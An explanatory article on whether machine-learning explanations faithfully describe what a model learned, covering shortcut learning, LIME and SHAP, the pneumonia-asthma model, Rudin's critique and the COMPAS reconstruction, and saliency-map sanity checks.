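# Descriptive Accuracy: Whether an Explanation Reflects What a Model Actually Learned

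## What descriptive accuracy means and why models learn unintended rules

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Engineers choose a general form, such as a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and feed it inputs with the right answers. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs match those answers. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model follows, and for most large models nobody can work it out by inspecting the numbers. People who use these models or are affected by their decisions therefore rely on explanations, such as a heat map over an X-ray, a ranked list of reasons for refusing a loan, or a paragraph of reasoning from a chatbot. Descriptive accuracy is how well such an explanation captures what the model actually learned.

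*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines descriptive accuracy as how far an interpretation method "objectively captures the relationships learned by machine-learning models". It also sets out two other standards, predictive accuracy and relevancy. Predictive accuracy is how well the model's outputs match the facts it is meant to predict. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into their problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient needs something different from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) still uses these three standards, as the bottom tier of a newer evaluation scheme.

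Two kinds of accuracy are necessary because error can enter both when the model approximates the world and when the explanation approximates the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write this as a chain, f ← h* ← g*, where f is the real phenomenon, h* the trained model and g* the explanation. Predictive accuracy is how well h* matches f, and descriptive accuracy is how well g* matches h*. Improving one does not improve the other. For example, a better heat map does not change how accurate a medical model's predictions are.

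### A toy X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital wants a model that detects a lung disease from chest X-rays. Its engineers collect 1,000 images, half from sick patients and half from healthy ones. Staff clip a small metal tag to some patients, mostly those from one busy ward, and the tag shows in the corner of the image. It appears in 95% of the images of sick patients and 5% of the images of healthy ones. The engineers want the model to base its predictions on the lungs, and this is the intended rule. The learned rule is the one the model computes after training, and the stated rule is the one an explanation attributes to the model.

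A rule that ignores the lungs and outputs "sick" whenever there is a tag correctly classifies 475 of the 500 sick patients and 475 of the 500 healthy ones, so it is 95% accurate. Suppose the best rule based on the lungs is 90% accurate, because the disease is sometimes hard to see. Training favours the tag rule because it adjusts the model to reduce mismatches between outputs and labels, regardless of how the model arrived at those outputs.

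In this example, combining the two cues would not make the model's verdicts more accurate than using the tag alone. If the lung rule is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the tags, then a tag multiplies the odds of illness by 19 (95 to 5), while suspicious lungs multiply them by 9 (90 to 10). The tag outweighs the lungs whenever they conflict, so the best possible verdict follows the tag for every patient, and the lungs can only affect how confident the model is.

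The usual safeguard, testing the model on images held back from training, fails here because those images come from the same hospital, with the same tags, so the tag rule scores 95% again. Suppose a second hospital buys the model, and staff there tag patients without regard to illness. If they tag the same share t of sick and healthy patients, the tag rule gets 500t of 500 sick patients right and 500(1 − t) of 500 healthy ones, for a total of 500 out of 1,000 whatever t is, which is no better than guessing. The lung rule still scores 90%, provided the disease looks the same there.

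*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports much the same pattern in real text. Its classifier sorted old newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One of the classifier's cues was the word "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The researchers also trained a second version on data with many such cues removed by hand, then tested both versions on web pages about the two subjects.

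| Rule or classifier | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Toy example, tag rule | 95% | 50% |
| Toy example, lung rule | 90% | 90% |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. The cleaned one also lost almost twenty points on the web pages, so the cleaning probably missed some cues.

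### Why training settles on the wrong rule

In the toy example, the tag is the better predictor on the data the engineers collected. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, in which the most accurate rule for the training data has to use a spurious cue. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in that data but has no real connection to the task. One of their examples is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink reflects a doctor's judgment, which may rest on things the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse.

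D'Amour and colleagues focus mainly on a different failure, which they call underspecification. If the tag in the toy example appeared on 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, both rules would score 90%. Which one the model learned would then depend on incidental choices, such as the random numbers that training starts from. The researchers trained models that differed only in such choices, checked that they scored equally well on held-out data, and then put them through stress tests. The models' behaviour diverged in every area tested, including medical imaging, language and health records. A failure caused by underspecification may therefore appear in only some trained copies of a model, whereas a structural failure should appear in all of them.

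Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a small example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to show how several rules can fit the same data. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these images perfectly: judge by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or judge by position. People use shape. The network used position, and when the researchers moved the objects around, its accuracy fell to chance. Nothing in the training images could have indicated that the designers wanted it to use shape. The rule a model learns also depends on the model's design. A convolutional network, the kind usually used for images, would not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes position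 hard to use.

More data of the same kind would not fix this, because ten thousand X-rays from the first hospital would carry the same tags in the same proportions.

Evidence also suggests that training favors some cues more than their predictive value justifies. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reviews cases where networks relied on a less predictive feature over a more predictive one, often because the weaker feature had a simpler relation to the label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a similar pattern in tasks where the right feature fully determines the label. In one standard bird classification test, the bird's body always determines the correct answer, yet models trained in the ordinary way still rely on less reliable cues.

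*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) supports part of this account with a proof. It studies a small two-layer network whose correct answer depends on whether two yes-or-no inputs differ, so the network must combine them to compute it. A third input is irrelevant to the true rule but matches the label in nearly all the training examples. The paper proves that standard training picks up the third input first, and exponentially fast. The network then gets most examples right by a comfortable margin, so little error remains to drive learning of the true rule. With roughly as much data as it would have needed to learn the true rule without the third input, the network approaches 100% accuracy on examples where that input matches the label and 0% where it doesn't.

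This result is stronger than the toy example because here the true rule predicts perfectly and the shortcut doesn't. But the proof requires the share of mismatched examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When that share stays fixed, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the shortcut.

### Three explanations of the same verdict

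Go back to the first hospital, and suppose that each verdict now arrives with an explanation that a radiologist can look at.

If the model relies on the lungs and the explanation cites the lungs, there is no problem. If the model relies on the metal tag and the explanation cites the tag, the model is bad but the explanation is accurate, so the radiologist can see the error and object. If the model relies on the tag but the explanation cites the lungs, the stated rule matches the intended rule but not the learned one.

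Ribeiro and colleagues tested how much an accurate explanation of a bad rule helps people judge a model. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. The students answered the same questions twice, so a second look may account for some of the change, but probably not most of it.

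If the explanations in that experiment had highlighted the animals' faces, nobody would have had a reason to change their mind, except perhaps in the wrong direction. A false account that repeats the intended rule is therefore the most dangerous of the three outcomes. In the toy hospital, the model has already scored 95% on the held-out test, and most of its verdicts are right, so they raise no suspicion. The radiologist is the last person who could catch the problem, and a heat map over the lungs gives them no reason to look further. The model then fails on patients at the second hospital. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make the same argument about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) extends the concern to language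 models that explain their own answers, where a persuasive explanation can make a wrong answer look right.

The ranking holds only if somebody acts on the explanation, because a false explanation that nobody reads does the same harm as no explanation.

An accurate explanation identifies what the model relies on, but it presents a tag in the same way as a shadow on the lung. As Oh and Jin argue, nothing in the explanation marks one feature as genuine and the other as an accident of data collection. The radiologist has to make that distinction, using knowledge of lungs and hospital procedure. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from experiments with image classifiers: a higher faithfulness score means that the explanation better captures the model's current decision process, but it does not establish that the model relies on the intended evidence.

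### Where explanations come from

One way to get an explanation is to build an interpretable model, whose form is simple enough for a person to read the rule directly. Murdoch and colleagues describe a list of seven if-then statements that predicts whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat will have a stroke within a year. Other researchers had derived it from the records of 12,586 patients, and its accuracy was competitive. With a list like that, the explanation is the model. (The rules can change a good deal when someone retrains the model, so they are a safer guide to what this model does than to what causes strokes.)

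The alternative is post hoc explanation, which means training whatever model predicts best and analysing it afterwards. This is the usual route for a black-box model, one whose workings are secret or too complex to follow. How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up varies from case to case. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box scored 0.917 and an interpretable model 0.900 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Post hoc explanations recovered most of what the interpretable model would have shown. This somewhat favours the black box, but the paper's method can't give an explanation credit for showing how features interact, and those interactions are often why a complex model is more accurate.

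Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify. For example, researchers treated attention weights, which set how much each word contributes inside many language models, as built-in explanations until several teams raised doubts about them.

Many post hoc methods produce a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Three ways of computing these scores are common.

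The simplest explanation method uses gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) calculates how fast the model's score for a class, such as "sick", would change if each pixel changed slightly. The size of that rate sets the pixel's brightness in a heat map, and the whole map takes a single backward pass through the network. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at", which claims more than the calculation supports. If the tag is so clear that dimming it slightly would leave the score unchanged, the gradient there is close to zero, even though the classification depends entirely on the tag. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the raw pixels, and produces a coarser map.

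LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, works by experiment. It divides the image into patches, greys out random selections of them, and records the black box's output each time. It then fits a small linear model g to the black box f by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

over the altered images z, where the weight π(z) is larger for images closer to the original. A limit on the number of patches keeps g readable, and its coefficients are the attribution. So LIME builds a surrogate model, a simple imitation that people read in place of the original, and it aims to be right only in the neighbourhood of one image. For the toy classifier, greying out the tag would change the output and greying out the lungs would not, so the tag should get nearly all the weight. The method has blind spots that its inventors point out. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they have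 a sepia tint, no selection of patches will reveal it.

SHAP is based on Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the players. The method starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's SHAP value is the average change from revealing it, taken over all possible orders. The values add up exactly to the difference between the output being explained and the average output.

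In the toy example, a tagged patient has suspicious lungs, and the model follows the tag alone, outputting 1 for a tag and 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.5, and revealing the tag raises it to 1. The effect of revealing the lungs depends on how one fills in the tag, which is still hidden. To save computation, many practical versions of SHAP assume that features are independent. Under that assumption, suspicious lungs carry no information about the tag, so the expected output stays at 0.5. SHAP then correctly assigns the full 0.5 increase to the tag and 0 to the lungs.

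But Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the true conditional expectation. Among patients with suspicious lungs, 90% are sick, so 86% have a tag, and revealing the lungs first moves the expected output from 0.5 to 0.86. Averaged over the two orders, the tag gets 0.32 and the lungs get 0.18. More than a third of the credit goes to a feature the model never uses, only because it is correlated with one the model does use. Both sets of numbers add up, but here the approximation describes the model better than the definition does.

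### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most researchers call descriptive accuracy "faithfulness", especially when discussing a single explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg list the two terms as synonyms. They contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. For example, if someone trains a text generator on human-written explanations and attaches it to a classifier, the generator's output will sound like a person's reasons regardless of how the classifier works.

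Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing faithfulness by asking experts whether an explanation looks right. Someone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so the experts rate its plausibility instead. For the toy model, a panel of radiologists would give the highest rating to the heat map over the lungs.

Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs also doesn't show whether they reflect what the model learned. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

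*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Some proxies delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. Others measure consistency. Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, divide descriptive accuracy into trueness and stability. A method can easily be stable without being true. For example, one that highlighted the lungs in every image would be perfectly stable but wrong every time for the tag model. Murdoch and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers often relied on a few hand-picked explanations that seemed reasonable. They preferred simulation, where the researcher generates data from a known rule, trains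 a model until it is nearly perfect, and checks whether the explanation recovers the rule.

Even a good explanation method will not be faithful everywhere. An explanation that a person can read leaves out most of what a large network does, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the network's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg think the many papers refuting methods this way have been unproductive. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs. A method might be faithful enough for a model that classifies film reviews but not for one that answers questions.

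## A pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers risk

The surest way to avoid an unfaithful explanation is to use a model that people can read for themselves. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisits a medical project from the mid-1990s whose researchers chose such a model even though it was somewhat less accurate.

The project's aim was to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit people at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The researchers trained several kinds of model on the same records, and the neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature a single fixed weight. (The score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing.)

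Another model learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but anyone could read it. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the project's doctors also suspected that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and get to a hospital sooner.

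A hospital that used this rule to decide admissions would send home the very patients who had survived because nobody sent them home.

Testing on more records would not have exposed the problem. Unlike the tag rule in the toy X-ray example, the asthma rule would probably keep scoring well at a second hospital, because doctors there also rush asthmatic patients to intensive care. It would fail only when someone used it to make decisions about care. The rule is correct as a prediction, and Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want a model that includes it, because asthmatic patients do survive more often under current treatment. The admissions rule, however, was meant to reflect how likely a patient is to die without hospital care, and the records could not show that for patients who had all received such care.

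### Why the researchers left the neural network out

Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma rule, without observing the rule in the network itself. They reasoned that if the rule-based system had picked up the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". The inference is a good one, because logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and the pattern improves predictions, so training for accuracy would favor it. The paper doesn't report a direct check, such as changing the asthma entry from no to yes in some patients' records and seeing whether the network's risk estimate fell.

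It would have settled only the question about asthma, though. The researchers knew several ways to repair that problem, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had thought to look for. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia may also get aggressive treatment, and if so, the network might recommend sending them home. The rule-based system could not rule out such patterns, since the network was more accurate and may have learned some that the rules missed.

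The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it represented this pattern as a single negative coefficient that a person could see and change. Choosing it reduced accuracy by 0.09 on one dataset and about 0.02 on the other.

### One curve per feature

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the second of those datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. A generalised additive model has the form

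log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

where the x's are the 46 facts recorded about each patient and β₀ is a baseline that applies to everyone. In logistic regression each f is a straight line. Here it can be any curve that training finds useful, and a person can look at it on a chart, with the feature along the bottom and the points it adds to the risk score up the side. The researchers also let the model use ten pairs of features jointly, out of 1,035 possible pairs, and drew each pair as a coloured grid. That makes 56 pictures, which together are the whole model.

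A prediction starts from a baseline of −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of dying. For an 86-year-old patient, the age curve adds 0.35, which brings the total to −1.85, or 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises the total to at least −0.85 and the chance of death to at least about 30%. If the other curves contribute nothing for this patient, the baseline, age and fever account for the whole prediction.

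The additive model scored 0.854 on patients held back from training, and 0.858 with the pairs included. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and two complex methods built from many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02, so the readable model performed roughly as well as they had.

The second chart in the paper plots the asthma term and shows the old pattern, in which asthma lowers the predicted risk. An expert can fix this by deleting the term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift everyone's estimate up or down.

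Two other charts looked suspicious in the same way. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, probably because those patients also get early and aggressive care. Researchers in the 1990s had not recognised either pattern. Caruana believes their neural network had also learned such patterns. If so, they were right to leave it out for the reason they gave.

Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the records before training doesn't solve the problem. This is likely because the model would learn part of the same pattern from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also in the records, and the pattern would then appear in charts where nobody expects it. Leaving asthma in during training gives the pattern its own chart, which an expert can then edit. Even so, when features overlap, how the model divides an effect among them is somewhat arbitrary. Caruana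 and colleagues note that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves for the other features.

Reading the curves also turned up oddities in the data. The heart-rate curve is flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute because the dataset has no patients recorded in that range, so the flat stretch is not a finding about healthy hearts. Staff apparently treated those rates as normal and entered zero. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump may be related to retirement and changes in health insurance. The second may be real or an accident of training.

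Models built with this method are hard to read in full when they have many terms. In the same paper, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. It was about as accurate as the best complex method, but 4,456 charts are too many to study, so the researchers displayed the six largest terms for each of three patients. They concede that six terms "cannot tell the full story". The model is still readable in principle, but in practice readers see only a selection of its terms.

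### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) argues that people should use a readable model, as the pneumonia researchers did, whenever a decision has serious consequences. The alternative is to keep a black box, f, and explain it with a separate surrogate model, g. If g matched f on every possible input, nobody would need f. Otherwise, g misdescribes f wherever the two differ. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that a person who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

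The first part is nearly true by definition. The conclusion is less secure, because anyone with access to both models can run them on the case at hand and see whether they agree. In Rudin's example, this would catch the tenth of cases where the models disagree.

It would not catch an imitation that matches the black box's outputs by using different information, which Rudin considers the more important failure. Her example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. In American data, both are correlated with race, so an imitation could predict the model's outputs fairly well with a rule about race. Used as an explanation, that rule would falsely attribute a Black defendant's predicted arrest to his race. If researchers could run both models on invented people, changing race while leaving age and record alone, they would see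 the imitation's predictions change while the original model's stayed the same. Data on real defendants hardly ever contain such clean comparisons.

Rudin proposes using an interpretable model from the start. She calls it a myth that this must reduce accuracy, at least for data organised into meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. The pneumonia work supports her only in part. With the methods available in the 1990s, a readable model scored 0.09 lower than a less readable one on one dataset, but by 2015 better methods had produced a readable model that performed as well as any other. The evidence on predicting new arrests favours her more clearly. Rudin reports that a model with three short rules is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula.

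### Reconstructing a secret score

Courts across the United States use COMPAS, sold by Northpointe (now equivant), in decisions about bail and parole. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes COMPAS, which isn't a machine-learning model, as the product of years of sociological research, so its makers know the formula. To everyone else it is as much of a black box as a neural network. It is also harder to study in one respect, because outsiders can't run it on inputs of their choosing and have to work backwards from the scores of real people.

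The news organisation ProPublica did this with defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 people that estimates how race, age, sex, prior offences, the current charge and later reoffending relate to getting a medium or high score instead of a low one. In the regression, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, with the other factors held equal.

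The published coefficients show that that figure applies to a white man and a Black man who are both aged 25 to 45, face a felony charge, have no prior offences and don't reoffend within two years. The regression gives the white man an 18% chance of a higher score and the Black man a 26% chance. If each man has five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, and the relative gap falls to 26%.

Readers could easily take this to mean that the formula uses race or a proxy for it. Whether that follows depends partly on how the regression handled age. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, in its 2018 preprint by Rudin, Wang and Coker, called the regression invalid because it assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica had instead sorted people into three age bands, under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45, and assigned the same age effect to everyone within a band. The 2020 article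 corrected the description but still objected that both approaches get the effect of age wrong.

To find out how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues started from the formula in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violent-risk score as a weighted sum. Current age and age at first arrest have negative weights, so older people score lower. History of violence, problems with work and education, and history of noncompliance have positive weights, so they can only raise the score.

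Under this formula, the lowest possible score at any age belongs to someone whose current arrest is their first and who has the lowest possible value on everything else. If the data contain such a person at most ages, the lowest score at each age shows the effect of age alone, even though the researchers lack many of the other answers. They plotted every defendant's score against age and looked at the lower edge of the points. If the guide's formula were right, that edge would be a straight line whose slope is the sum of the two age weights.

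Rudin and colleagues approximated the curved edge with straight segments. For each score, they used about a hundred people whose age seemed to be the only factor affecting that score.

| COMPAS score | Age | Change in raw score per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| General | up to 33.27 | −0.056 |
| General | 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 |
| General | over 49.82 | −0.021 |
| Violent | up to 21.77 | −0.205 |
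| Violent | 21.77 to 34.51 | −0.070 |
| Violent | 34.51 to 47.91 | −0.040 |
| Violent | over 47.91 | −0.026 |

Each additional year of age lowers the violent score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50. ProPublica puts 18-year-olds and 24-year-olds together in its youngest age band, although on these slopes their violent scores differ by 0.92 because of age alone.

Age bands this coarse can produce an apparent effect of race. Suppose a formula used only age, and the Black defendants in the middle band were on average four years younger than the white defendants. The Black defendants' scores would be 0.1 to 0.2 points higher on the general scale. Because the regression doesn't account for age differences within a band, this gap would appear as an effect of race.

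Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and used criminal history, with and without race, to predict the remainder. Adding race helped very little, reducing the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 in a linear model of the general score. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica's inference did not follow.

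The second conclusion is better supported than the first. The typical error isn't very sensitive to modest effects. If one of two equally large groups scored 0.2 points higher for no reason other than group membership, telling the model each person's group would only lower an error of 0.573 to about 0.564. Yet a difference of 0.2 points is as much as a young defendant's general score falls in three and a half years. The figures are therefore consistent with a modest effect of something correlated with race, such as the answers about jobs and schooling, which the researchers didn't have.

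ProPublica's other main finding doesn't depend on the regression. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Rudin and colleagues respond that a model based entirely on age would look just as unfair by that standard, which is an argument about what fairness means, not about what COMPAS computes.

ProPublica had already defended the regression against Northpointe, which called it misspecified. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* explains that the reporters were looking for a relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other variables, which is a more modest aim than explaining the formula. Rudin recommends calling such results "summaries of predictions", and using that term might have prevented much of the dispute. But the 45% figure would still be flawed, because a regression that controls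 for age only in broad bands does not fully control for age.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

In using the lower-edge method, Rudin and colleagues assume that the score is a sum of separate terms, that everything except the two ages can only raise it, and that, for most ages, some people have minimal values on everything else. They could check the last assumption for criminal history, where they had most of the inputs, but they had no data on the 12 questions about work and education. Teenagers have had little time to finish school or find steady work, so perhaps hardly any 18-year-olds get the minimum on those questions. The lower edge at 18 would then include some points for work and education, and the curve would look steeper among the young than it would from age alone. The researchers think the least risky answers are common enough for this not to matter, but they acknowledge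 that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

Other evidence also suggests that age matters a great deal. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) describes a separate reconstruction by the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin, who attributed roughly 60% of the violent score to age and found a sharp decline between 18 and 30. Rudin and colleagues object that this work used linear models. They think that a team that included Caruana probably chose the right form when it fitted an additive model to COMPAS scores, but that its data lacked some of COMPAS's inputs and age may have stood in for them. The pneumonia charts can't be wrong in this way because their curves are the model, whereas curves fitted to another model's outputs are an explanation of that model and can be wrong about it.

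In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) respond to Northpointe's reply, written by Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza. Jackson and Mendoza wrote that the critics had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a technical one, and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the scope of a guide for practitioners. Rudin and colleagues answered that the informal description was an equation. They also took the reply as a sign that COMPAS may well transform age before weighting it. That seems a fair reading, although the company did not spell it out. If it is correct, their curve is roughly right, and the guide is wrong even though it came from people who knew the formula.

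The 2020 article reported that COMPAS seemed to depend surprisingly little on criminal history. Northpointe pointed out that the formula counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When the researchers recalculated with arrests, a clearer relationship began to appear, so the surprising result may have been partly due to the wrong input.

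Rudin had also argued that a score with more than 130 inputs is prone to typing errors, because if staff get 1% of entries wrong, most forms will contain a mistake. But equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, written about a different study, states that the risk score has six inputs and that most of the 137 questions are for assessing what help a person needs. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent score uses at most 26 of the questions. At the same error rate, about 23% of forms would then have a mistake that could affect the violent score, compared with 73% if all 130 entries counted. The problem is smaller than Rudin first suggested, but a defendant who can't see the formula still can't show that an error changed the result.

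### When a wrong explanation is good enough

Several philosophers think Rudin's logical argument sets too high a standard for explanations. Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), compares simplified explanations of black boxes to idealised models in science, which misrepresent their subject but still help people understand it. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. This is false of every gas, but the law still correctly relates pressure, volume and temperature under ordinary conditions. Andrés Páez similarly argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the purpose of an explanation is to give particular people understanding, and that a simpler substitute model can sometimes do that.

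This is a good answer to the claim that an explanation is useless if it is wrong anywhere, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to trust a given explanation. Chemists know that the gas law breaks down at high pressure and low temperature because they can compare it with measurements of real gases. Emily Sullivan, in *SIDEs* (2024), accepts that falsehood alone is no objection, but wants researchers to evaluate whether each simplification is a successful idealisation or a deceptive one. She judges that leading feature-importance methods fall short.

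The COMPAS dispute suggests that the answer also depends on what someone wants to know. ProPublica's regression used three age bands, which were enough to show that young defendants get higher scores, as every later reconstruction also found. But the bands work badly for isolating the effect of race, because the age detail they leave out is correlated with race. A measure of overall agreement between the regression and COMPAS would not have shown that the bands suit the first use but not the second.

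Rudin's alternative avoids the problem wherever a readable model performs well enough. That covers a good deal of medicine, credit and criminal justice, where the inputs are a few dozen meaningful facts. Language models, however, take in raw text, and their abilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Two 2025 papers describe attempts to make such models more readable by design. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, by Chung-En Sun and colleagues, adds a layer of named concepts to a language model so people can see which concepts influenced an output. The network that computes the concept scores remains opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their connections set to zero, then traced how the models carried out some simple tasks. The sparser models were easier to read but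 less capable, and the researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections.

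## Heat maps that barely change when the model is randomised

The best image classifiers are black boxes, so people usually explain them with heat maps. It is hard to tell whether a map is faithful, because usually nobody knows what the correct one would look like. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a way to detect some bad maps without knowing the correct one. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers and the heat map stays the same, the map can't have been describing what the network learned.

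An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that highlights sharp changes in brightness, would fail the randomisation test because it uses only the image. Its output for a photograph of a bird is the same whether the network recognises birds perfectly or has never been trained.

### Two ways to destroy what a network learned

A deep network processes an image in a series of layers. In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues made a heat map for a trained network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and made the map again. They continued towards the input, one layer or block at a time, until no learned weights were left. In a variant, they randomised only one layer and left the others intact. Their largest network, Inception v3, recognises everyday objects in photographs, and they randomised it in 17 stages. They also tested small networks trained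 on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the digit and clothing images and trained new networks until each one matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of its training images. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, so these networks did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared each network's heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same test images.

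The researchers measured the similarity between heat maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare how two maps order the pixels by importance. One kept the sign of each pixel's score, which shows whether the pixel counts for or against the class, and the other ignored it. The remaining two compared the maps' local structure. When the researchers compared real heat maps with random noise, all four measures were close to zero, so a high value indicates real similarity.

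The gradient method and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation also calculates gradients, but it discards negative values at each step back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. "Gradient × input" and integrated gradients had mixed results. The first multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, and the second does something similar with gradients added up along a path from a blank image to the real one.

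| Method | Weights randomised | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs are scrambled, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays almost the same | Map changes, but still covers most of the digit |

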